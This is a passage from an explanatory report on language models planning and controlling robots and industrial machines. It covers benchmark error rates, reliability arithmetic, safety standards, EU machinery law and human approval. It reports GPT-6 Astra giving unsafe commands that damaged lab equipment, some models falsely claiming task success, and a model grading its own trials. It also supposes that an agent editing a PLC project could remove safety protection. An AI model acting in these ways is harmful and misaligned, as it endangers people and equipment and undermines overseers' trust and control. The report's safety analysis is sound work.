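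Other limits of PLCWorld make real machines look easier than they are. Nobody has compared its simulated plants with measurements from physical equipment. The simulation also leaves out contact forces, so a workpiece never slips out of jaws that grip it too weakly.

### Good plans, failed movements

In recent robot trials, robots usually received correct plans but often failed to carry them out. *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (2026) tested a service robot on ten tasks. All ten plans were correct, but the robot completed only six tasks. In one failure, the vision software did not find a bottle under the room's lighting. In another, the robot had drifted from the position used in the plan. In *LLM-guided Planar Loco-Manipulation for Quadruped Robots* (2026), the planner for a four-legged robot chose the right sequence of skills in 44 of 45 trials, but the robot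 finished the task in only 34. The one wrong plan routed the robot through a gap slightly narrower than its body.

*ROSWORLD* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference most cleanly. Five models carried out the same 40 computer tasks, such as editing a document, in two ways. In one, they sent clicks and keystrokes directly to the computer. In the other, they controlled a simulated robot that had to press the keys and move the mouse. The goals and scoring were identical.

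The models completed 185 of 200 attempts with direct input, 49 through a robot arm with a rigid probe, and 47 through two arms with hands. GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 23 tasks with the probe and 28 with the hands. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 11 with the probe and three with the hands. Hands can hold down two keys at once, but they also touch keys by accident. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash completed no tasks with either robot.

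Most failures came from presses that were too shallow, hit the wrong key or involved another part of the robot. Only a few ended with a false claim of success, which is better than in some of the tests described earlier. The drop from desktop performance is probably larger than it would be for a random set of tasks, because Ma and colleagues chose tasks that models already did well on the desktop.

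The same models score very differently in other simulations. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra directly controlled robot arms in the 42 tasks of the RoboDojo benchmark. It succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 trials, compared with 19.3% for the best of the 40 specialised robot models on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9%. In *RobotWorld* (2026), which covers many kinds of robot, GPT-6 Astra completed 16 of 84 tasks and Opus 5.5 completed 13, while 63 of the tasks were not completed by any model. GPT-6 Astra scored 49.8% in *RoboARCade* (2026), but neither it nor Opus 5.5 completed any of the 25 test tasks in *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026).

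Success also falls quickly as the number of goals grows. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Opus 5.5 attempted ten sequences of five goals each. It reached at least one goal in eight sequences, at least three goals in four sequences, and all five goals in only one sequence.

### Trials on real robots

*Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results on real hardware. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex, could request camera images, write programs for the robot and revise them after seeing what happened. Its tasks included assembling parts from a video, building block towers, turning dice and folding a towel. Across the published results, it succeeded in 64 of 70 trials. It did worst at folding a towel with both arms moving at once, succeeding in three of five trials.

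This reliability took a lot of time. Successful trials averaged between 11 and 51 minutes, depending on the task, and used $7 to $24 worth of tokens. A faster version, which sends several movements at once and stops if one goes wrong, cut the averages to between 4 and 17 minutes. It succeeded in 24 of 25 trials on five of the tasks.

In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) used the same make of arm but allowed only 40 actions per trial. They tested nine models on six tasks, with 20 trials of each, and gave partial credit for finished stages. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest average score, at 48.4%, and Opus 5.5 was almost level. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.5% at the reasoning effort that Jia and colleagues used. The stronger models usually made steady progress until they ran out of actions or did something they could not undo, such as knocking an object off the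 table or shooting a pen lid out of reach.

Grasping was a common problem. GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash closed the gripper on nothing in roughly a third of their attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64%. A bowl-stacking task had no sensor like `PartHeld` to confirm a grasp. The bowls' walls were so thin that the gripper gave the same reading whether or not it held one, so the models could only find out by lifting. The five stronger models consistently did this and stacked the bowls in at least 70% of their trials. The four weaker ones often let go of bowls they were already holding and tried again, and none succeeded in more than 25%.

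The record score doubled about every 54 days from July to October 2026. It can't double much longer, because the maximum is 100%. Partial credit also makes the results look better than a count of finished tasks would. GPT-6 Astra graded all the trials, including its own.

Zhang and colleagues stopped their trials on real robots early because GPT-6 Astra repeatedly gave unsafe commands, some of which damaged the equipment. They therefore reported no success rate.

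### The rates side by side

The table turns the main results from this and earlier sections into error rates.

| Output | Model | Grounding and checks | Out of | Counted as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC programs, Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Description and signal list | 301 programs | Does not compile, or any output wrong in any scan | 15.6% |
| The same, with CycleGen | GPT-5.5 | Also compiler messages and the model's own tests | 301 programs | The same | 13.3% |
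| PLC programs, Kim and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Description and signal list | 1,419 cases | Simulated plant does not complete the task | 37.4% |
| Factory data queries, Siemens experiment | Qwen3-32B | Identifiers limited to an ontology's list | 72 queries | Wrong result | 0% |
| Household robot plans, Nam and colleagues | GPT-4o | Knowledge graph and planner | 150 tasks | Plan does not achieve the task | 11.3% |
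| Repair answers, Bosch's SuSi-RAG | GPT-4.5 in the pilot | Past repair records | 10,664 answers | A user flagged it and an expert agreed | At least 3.75% |
| Code for laboratory devices, LabCompiler | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Corrected protocol and device limits | All device programs | Breaks a limit or fails in simulation | 36.7% |
| Computer tasks by simulated robot, Ma and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | Cameras and robot's own sensors | 40 tasks | Computer does not reach the required state | 30% with hands |
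| Simulated arm movements, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | Cameras and robot's position | 2,100 trials | Task not fully completed | 77.5% |
| Real arm movements, Jia and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | Cameras, depth readings and programs it can revise | 70 trials | People judged that the task failed | 8.6% |

The rates measure different things, so we can't conclude from them that repair answers are safer than PLC programs or that real robots are easier to control than simulated ones.

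Error rates can differ several-fold depending only on what counts as an error. Bosch's 3.75% error rate includes only mistakes that someone noticed and reported, while CycleBench inspects every output of every program. When an expert graded answers in the Bosch pilot, the error rate was at least 17%.

The error rate also depends on how errors are counted. PLCWorld runs a program for a hard material-handling task under eight conditions on average, and one for an easy task under about three, so a bad program for a hard task counts more often. If the six task groups were weighted by their number of tasks instead, GPT-5.5's error rate would be about 34% rather than 37.4%.

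How people connect a model to a machine can matter more than which model they use. Two studies used simulated arm tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), models that saw only images and gripper readings and chose each movement themselves completed between zero and 5.5% of the tasks. In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026), a Claude agent completed 84.9%, but it could read simulator data that a camera would not provide. In RoboDojo, GPT-6 Astra copied a demonstrated sorting sequence correctly in 36% of trials when it controlled the arm directly, and in 98% when it used the agent software from *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026).

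*CaP-X* (2026) points out a related problem with evaluating robots whose programs call ready-made skills. If an engineer has already written a reliable `pick`, a high success rate may be due more to the engineer's work than to the model's. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra no such skills, which is one reason the error rate they report is so high.

Finally, the tests differ in their time limits and the ages of their models. Jia and colleagues gave the robot up to two hours, far longer than most factories could allow for a task with a few blocks. The household plans came from GPT-4o, which is years older than GPT-6 Astra but had a planner to order its steps.

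Comparisons within one study, such as the one with and without CycleGen, are much more reliable because the tasks and scoring stay the same. An engineer choosing between two models for the gripper cell would learn more from running both models' programs in a simulation of that cell than from comparing any two rows of this table.

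## What an error rate means for physical risk

An 11% error rate isn't enough to estimate how often a machine will hurt somebody. Most wrong instructions for the gripper cell would put a workpiece in the wrong bin or leave the lift waiting, but a few might drive the lift into an operator's hand. An engineer also needs to know how many instructions the machine runs, how many wrong ones the checks catch, and what can still stop the machine if one gets through.

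### Errors over many steps

If every step of a plan is right with probability p, and errors are independent of each other, the chance that all n steps are right is:

```
P(all n steps right) = p^n
```

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes all eight steps of the gripper cell without error 92% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes 100 steps without error 90% of the time. The number of steps it can complete half the time rises from about 69 to about 690, so a gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy per step makes it feasible to do tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes this point about language models in general.

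Real models do worse than the formula predicts if an engineer estimates p from a short test. In the same paper, accuracy per step fell as the number of steps grew, even though the models received the plan and all the knowledge they needed. This was partly because the models made more mistakes when the text so far contained their own earlier errors. Larger models had this problem too, but reasoning before answering reduced it. *LEAD* (2026) also reports that accuracy drops quickly over long sequences of simple steps.

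The effect of earlier errors doesn't change the chance of a flawless run, since it begins only after the first mistake. But it makes recovery harder, and recovery matters a great deal. If r is the chance that the system notices and repairs an error, then:

```
P(step ends well) = p + (1 − p) × r
```

If each step is correct 99% of the time and 80% of errors are corrected, a step ends well 99.8% of the time. A 100-step task then succeeds 82% of the time, compared with 37% without correction. If ten of those steps are irreversible, such as adding a reagent, the success rate drops to 76%.

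Errors can also share a cause. A model that has confused the two bins will get every `place` action wrong. Suppose plans of 100 steps contain one wrong step on average. If the errors are independent, 63% of the plans contain at least one. If they always occur together, only 1% of the plans contain any, but all 100 steps in those plans are wrong. A PLC program is close to this second case, because a model writes it once and the controller may run it thousands of times. A faulty line causes the same error in every cycle until somebody corrects it.

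### How little a run without errors proves

When a test finds no errors, the true error rate can still be well above zero. The usual way to put a limit on it is to find the error rate e at which a perfect result would be a 1-in-20 stroke of luck:

```
(1 − e)^n = 0.05,   so e ≈ 3/n
```

| Trials without an error | Error rate that the result cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 72 | 4% |
| 149 | 2% |
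| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

The first three rows correspond to results from earlier sections. With its rules, Claude Opus 4 found all 15 faulty laboratory scripts, but this result is compatible with a true miss rate of almost one in five. The Siemens assistant answered all 72 queries correctly when it had to choose from a list, and all 149 plans from OntoPlan were executable.

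OntoPlan's planner guarantees executable plans by design, so its result needs no statistical support. The Siemens list likewise rules out invented stations, so the 4% limit applies only to whether the model chose the right station.

Even 4% may be too low, because the calculation treats the 72 queries as independent. They covered six simulated operations, with 12 queries each. If the model always got either all or none of the queries about an operation right, the test would amount to six trials, and the limit would be 39%. That is an extreme assumption, but it shows why 72 varied queries are better evidence than 72 similar ones. The limit also doesn't apply to unusual requests if the test contained only ordinary ones.

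### A calculation for the gripper cell

Suppose that a language model writes a new plan for each operator's request. The cell runs one eight-hour shift on 250 days a year and receives 200 requests a day, or 50,000 a year. The other inputs are invented, though the first is close to OntoPlan's error rate:

- One plan in ten is wrong.
- Two checks each catch 90% of the wrong plans.
- Of the wrong plans that run, one in 1,000 moves the lift while an operator's hand is in the way.
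- A separate safety controller monitors a light curtain, a row of light beams across the opening of the cell. It cuts the power to the lift when a hand breaks a beam, but fails to do so one time in 1,000.

The table gives the yearly numbers under three assumptions about how the errors are related.

| Per year | Checks miss different errors | Checks miss the same errors | Safety controller shares the mistake too |
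|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong plans | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Missed by the first check | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Missed by both checks | 50 | 500 | 500 |
| Lift moves towards a hand | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Safety controller does not stop it | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| Average time between injuries | 20,000 years | 2,000 years | 2 years |

If both checks miss the same errors, the second adds nothing and injuries become ten times as frequent. Real checks probably fall between the first two columns. A program and the properties used to check it can share a mistake, as the `X22` case showed.

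Injuries are much more frequent in the last column. It could apply if the language model had also written the safety controller's program, or if an engineer had used the model's wrong description of the lift's reach to decide where to put the light curtain. The column pessimistically assumes that the safety controller fails in every dangerous case, but even if the controller failed in only one in ten, there would be an injury about every 20 years.

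The least certain input is the share of wrong plans that endanger somebody. Checks may remove the harmless errors first, since an invented name is easy to detect and usually just stops the machine, so the wrong plans that remain could be more dangerous than average. In PLCWorld, 215 of GPT-5.5's 504 failed runs (43%) also broke a safety rule. The plant was simulated, so this is not an injury rate, but it suggests that dangerous movements are a common kind of failure. If one wrong plan in ten endangered a hand, the 2,000 years in the middle column would fall to about 20.

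### Failure rates per hour

Engineers call a protection that depends on a control system a *safety function*. In the gripper cell, it is the light curtain and controller stopping the lift. IEC 61508, the general international standard for such functions, grades them by safety integrity level (SIL), and ISO 13849-1, a standard for machinery, grades them by performance level (PL). When a machine needs the function often or continuously, both standards set limits on how frequently it may fail dangerously:

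| Dangerous failures per hour | ISO 13849-1 | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | PL a | none |
| 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | PL b | SIL 1 |
| 1 to 3 in a million | PL c | SIL 1 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | PL d | SIL 2 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | PL e | SIL 3 |

(IEC 61508 also has a SIL 4, which is ten times stricter than SIL 3.)

The safety controller in the example is at the limit of PL d. Suppose it fails unnoticed once in a million hours and is tested once a year, after 2,000 hours of operation. A failure then lasts 1,000 hours on average before the test reveals it, so the controller is out of action 0.1% of the time, which is the "one time in 1,000". This conversion from an hourly rate to a probability works only if dangerous movements are rare. If the lift endangered a hand every day, the first injury would soon reveal a failed controller,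 and injuries would occur about as often as the controller failed. IEC 61508 therefore uses a probability per demand for functions that a machine needs no more than once a year, and a rate per hour for the others.

The error rates in the previous section are percentages of instructions, so they cannot be entered directly into this table. At an error rate of 10%, a cell that receives 25 requests an hour gets 2.5 wrong plans an hour, while a cell that receives one request an hour gets one wrong plan every ten hours. Also, only dangerous failures of the safety function count under the standards, whereas benchmark error rates include mistakes such as putting a workpiece in the wrong bin.

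To serve as a PL d safety function itself, a language model generating 25 plans an hour would have to produce fewer than one dangerous plan in 25 million. By the rule in the previous table, demonstrating this would take three million hours without a dangerous plan, or 1,500 years of single shifts. A thousand identical cells could do it in a year and a half, but the factory would probably want a newer model by then.

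A long test would still not satisfy IEC 61508, whose numerical limits mainly concern random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks. For design and software mistakes, the standard sets requirements for how engineers specify, write and test the system. A language model's errors are closer to design and software mistakes, and nobody can specify and test the model's response to every possible request.

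### Robot standards

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, got a new edition in February 2025. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the 2011 edition required PL d for all safety-related control functions. The new edition lists the usual safety functions and gives each a default level. An emergency stop needs PL c. A protective stop, such as one that a light curtain triggers, needs PL d, and so does the function that limits a robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 millimetres per second. A designer may choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment. Very weak robots that pose no significant hazard now have their own class, usually with PL b.

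According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the standard covers industrial robots, which move along three or more axes, and does not apply to surgical robots or robots that serve consumers. It therefore would not cover the household robots in many of the evaluations. It also would not cover the gripper cell, whose lift moves along only two axes, although ISO 13849-1 could still apply to the cell's light curtain.

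Following a standard is voluntary, but it makes legal compliance easier. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) listed both parts of the new ISO 10218 in September. A manufacturer that follows them can now presume that its robot meets the EU Machinery Directive requirements that they cover. That list and the directive both expire on 20 January 2027. After that, the presumption will depend on a listing under the law that replaces the directive.

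### The EU Machinery Regulation

The replacement is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to design control systems so that neither errors in their logic nor foreseeable mistakes by operators lead to hazardous situations. It makes no exception for logic written by a language model. Manufacturers must also pay particular attention to preventing a machine from dropping or throwing a piece it holds.

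The Regulation sets additional rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which must not act outside their defined task and movement space. If such behaviour comes from machine learning and performs a safety function, an outside body must assess it. The Regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a language model that no longer changes after training.

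A factory that connects a language model to an existing cell may have duties too. The Regulation treats the change as a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not foresee it and it creates a hazard that calls for new guards and a modified safety control system. Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's obligations. Machinery built specially for research and for temporary use in a laboratory is exempt, which might cover a test rig for one experiment but probably not a commercial liquid-handling robot.

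The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the directly applicable high-risk rules of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers may rely on standards adopted under the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements apply in the meantime.

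Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person and leaves no record that would let the driver find out why. The Machinery Regulation does require some self-evolving safety systems to record data on their decisions, and manufacturers to keep it for a year. But the data is only for showing a national authority that the machine complies, so the requirement would not give the driver access to it. Their criticism therefore seems fair on this point, although "limbo", their word for the period until 2028, overstates the gap in the rules.

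### Keeping the model outside the safety function

The calculation for the gripper cell is a strong reason to let a language model plan movements but not decide whether it is safe to move. The light curtain's controller cuts the power whenever something breaks a beam, regardless of the request or the plan. An engineer can test this in a few minutes. When the factory changes language models, the engineer doesn't have to repeat the whole assessment as long as the machine's speed, reach and forces stay within the limits the safety system enforces.

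The language model should have no way to change the safety controller's program, settings or input signals. Otherwise, an agent with permission to edit "the PLC project" could remove the protection while trying to fix a machine that keeps stopping.

The separation is harder to achieve where people and machines share a space. A forklift in a warehouse cannot work behind a light curtain, and a camera with a trained neural network may detect a person whom simpler sensors would miss. That is an argument for using machine-learning detectors with one narrow task in safety functions, but not for giving the same responsibility to a model that writes plans.

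### What a safety controller does not protect

A safety controller that protects people may not protect the product. In the gripper cell, between 50 and 500 wrong plans a year get past the checks. If one in 20 of these breaks something or ruins a workpiece, the factory has 2.5 to 25 such losses a year, and the light curtain prevents none of them when nobody is nearby. A milling machine with its door closed can drive a tool into a clamp without triggering any protection for the operator. A liquid-handling robot can reuse a contaminated tip while making only normal movements, which would not trigger a safety stop.

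Stopping can itself cause a loss. If a protective stop interrupts a cut or a timed chemical reaction, the operator is safe but the part or sample may be useless.

Engineers can protect equipment the same way they protect people, with simple rules that the language model cannot override. For the gripper cell, ordinary PLC code could block all sideways travel unless `LiftIsUp` is TRUE, and refuse to open the jaws unless the lift is down at a bin. These rules don't need the reliability of PL d, and they would prevent collisions and dropped workpieces whatever plan the model wrote. They can't check whether a workpiece belongs in bin A or bin B, so correct sorting still depends on correct grounding.

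Some errors also hurt people far from the machine. A wrong torque can make a part fail months later, and a contaminated control can lead to a wrong test result. Repair instructions pose a more immediate danger because technicians often have to open guards or switch off protective devices. If the model leaves out the step that shuts off the compressed air, the jaws can still close, and the light curtain may be off when they do.

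### Human approval

Many systems leave the last decision to a person. Suppose the second check in the gripper cell is an operator who approves each plan. The first check leaves 182 plans a day for the operator to review, of which two are wrong. At 30 seconds each, the review takes an hour and a half a day. If the operator catches 90% of the wrong plans, 50 a year get through, as in the first column of the table, and the number rises to 250 if the operator catches only half.

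The lower figure may well be more realistic. In visual search experiments, people miss rare targets more often than common ones, and only one in 91 of these plans is wrong. *FlowExtract* notes that reviewers tend to spot omissions more easily than false details, so an operator might notice that a plan never closes the gripper but overlook a wrong bin number.

Approval also depends on what a person can see in the text. In the household robot study by Wang, Yang and colleagues, some plans that evaluators had judged correct still failed on the robot. At Bosch, about three in four of the errors users flagged were real, but this doesn't measure what share of all errors users noticed. A factory could measure that share by planting known errors among the plans and counting how many its operators find.

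People can still be very good reviewers when they know something the software doesn't, like the researcher who spotted the missing step to unseal a plate. Reviews will probably work better if software simulates the movement, highlights what differs from the last approved plan and asks for approval only when an action is new or irreversible. With ten plans a day instead of 182, the operator could check each one against the actual cell.

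An operator's approval is still a poor substitute for a safety function. The Machinery Regulation requires that foreseeable human errors during operation do not lead to hazardous situations, and approving a bad plan at the end of a long shift is surely foreseeable. Ståhl and Romani argue that responsibility for new risks must stay with those who design, make and deploy the technology. An "Approve" button can easily shift that responsibility to the operator, who will be on record after an accident as having pressed it.

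### Physical incidents

In trials by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, commands generated by GPT-6 Astra damaged equipment. The model directly controlled a real robot arm in a research laboratory, so the trials don't provide an accident rate for factories.

Two better-known industrial incidents, Stuxnet and Triton, were deliberate attacks, so neither is evidence about hallucination. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) describes Stuxnet as malicious software that manipulated PLCs and destroyed uranium centrifuges while avoiding detection, and Triton as malicious software that attacked industrial safety systems. Stuxnet does show that a controller will carry out destructive commands as readily as useful ones, and Triton shows that a safety controller can't protect people if other software can rewrite it.

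In *Generative AI Agents in Autonomous Machines*, Jabbour and Janapa Reddi (2024) argue that errors such as hallucinations become more serious when a model controls something physical, and they recommend safety scorecards for such systems. Accident records would also be useful, but only if they include who or what wrote the instructions. If a report gives the cause of a collision as "programming error", readers can't tell whether an engineer or a language model wrote the program.
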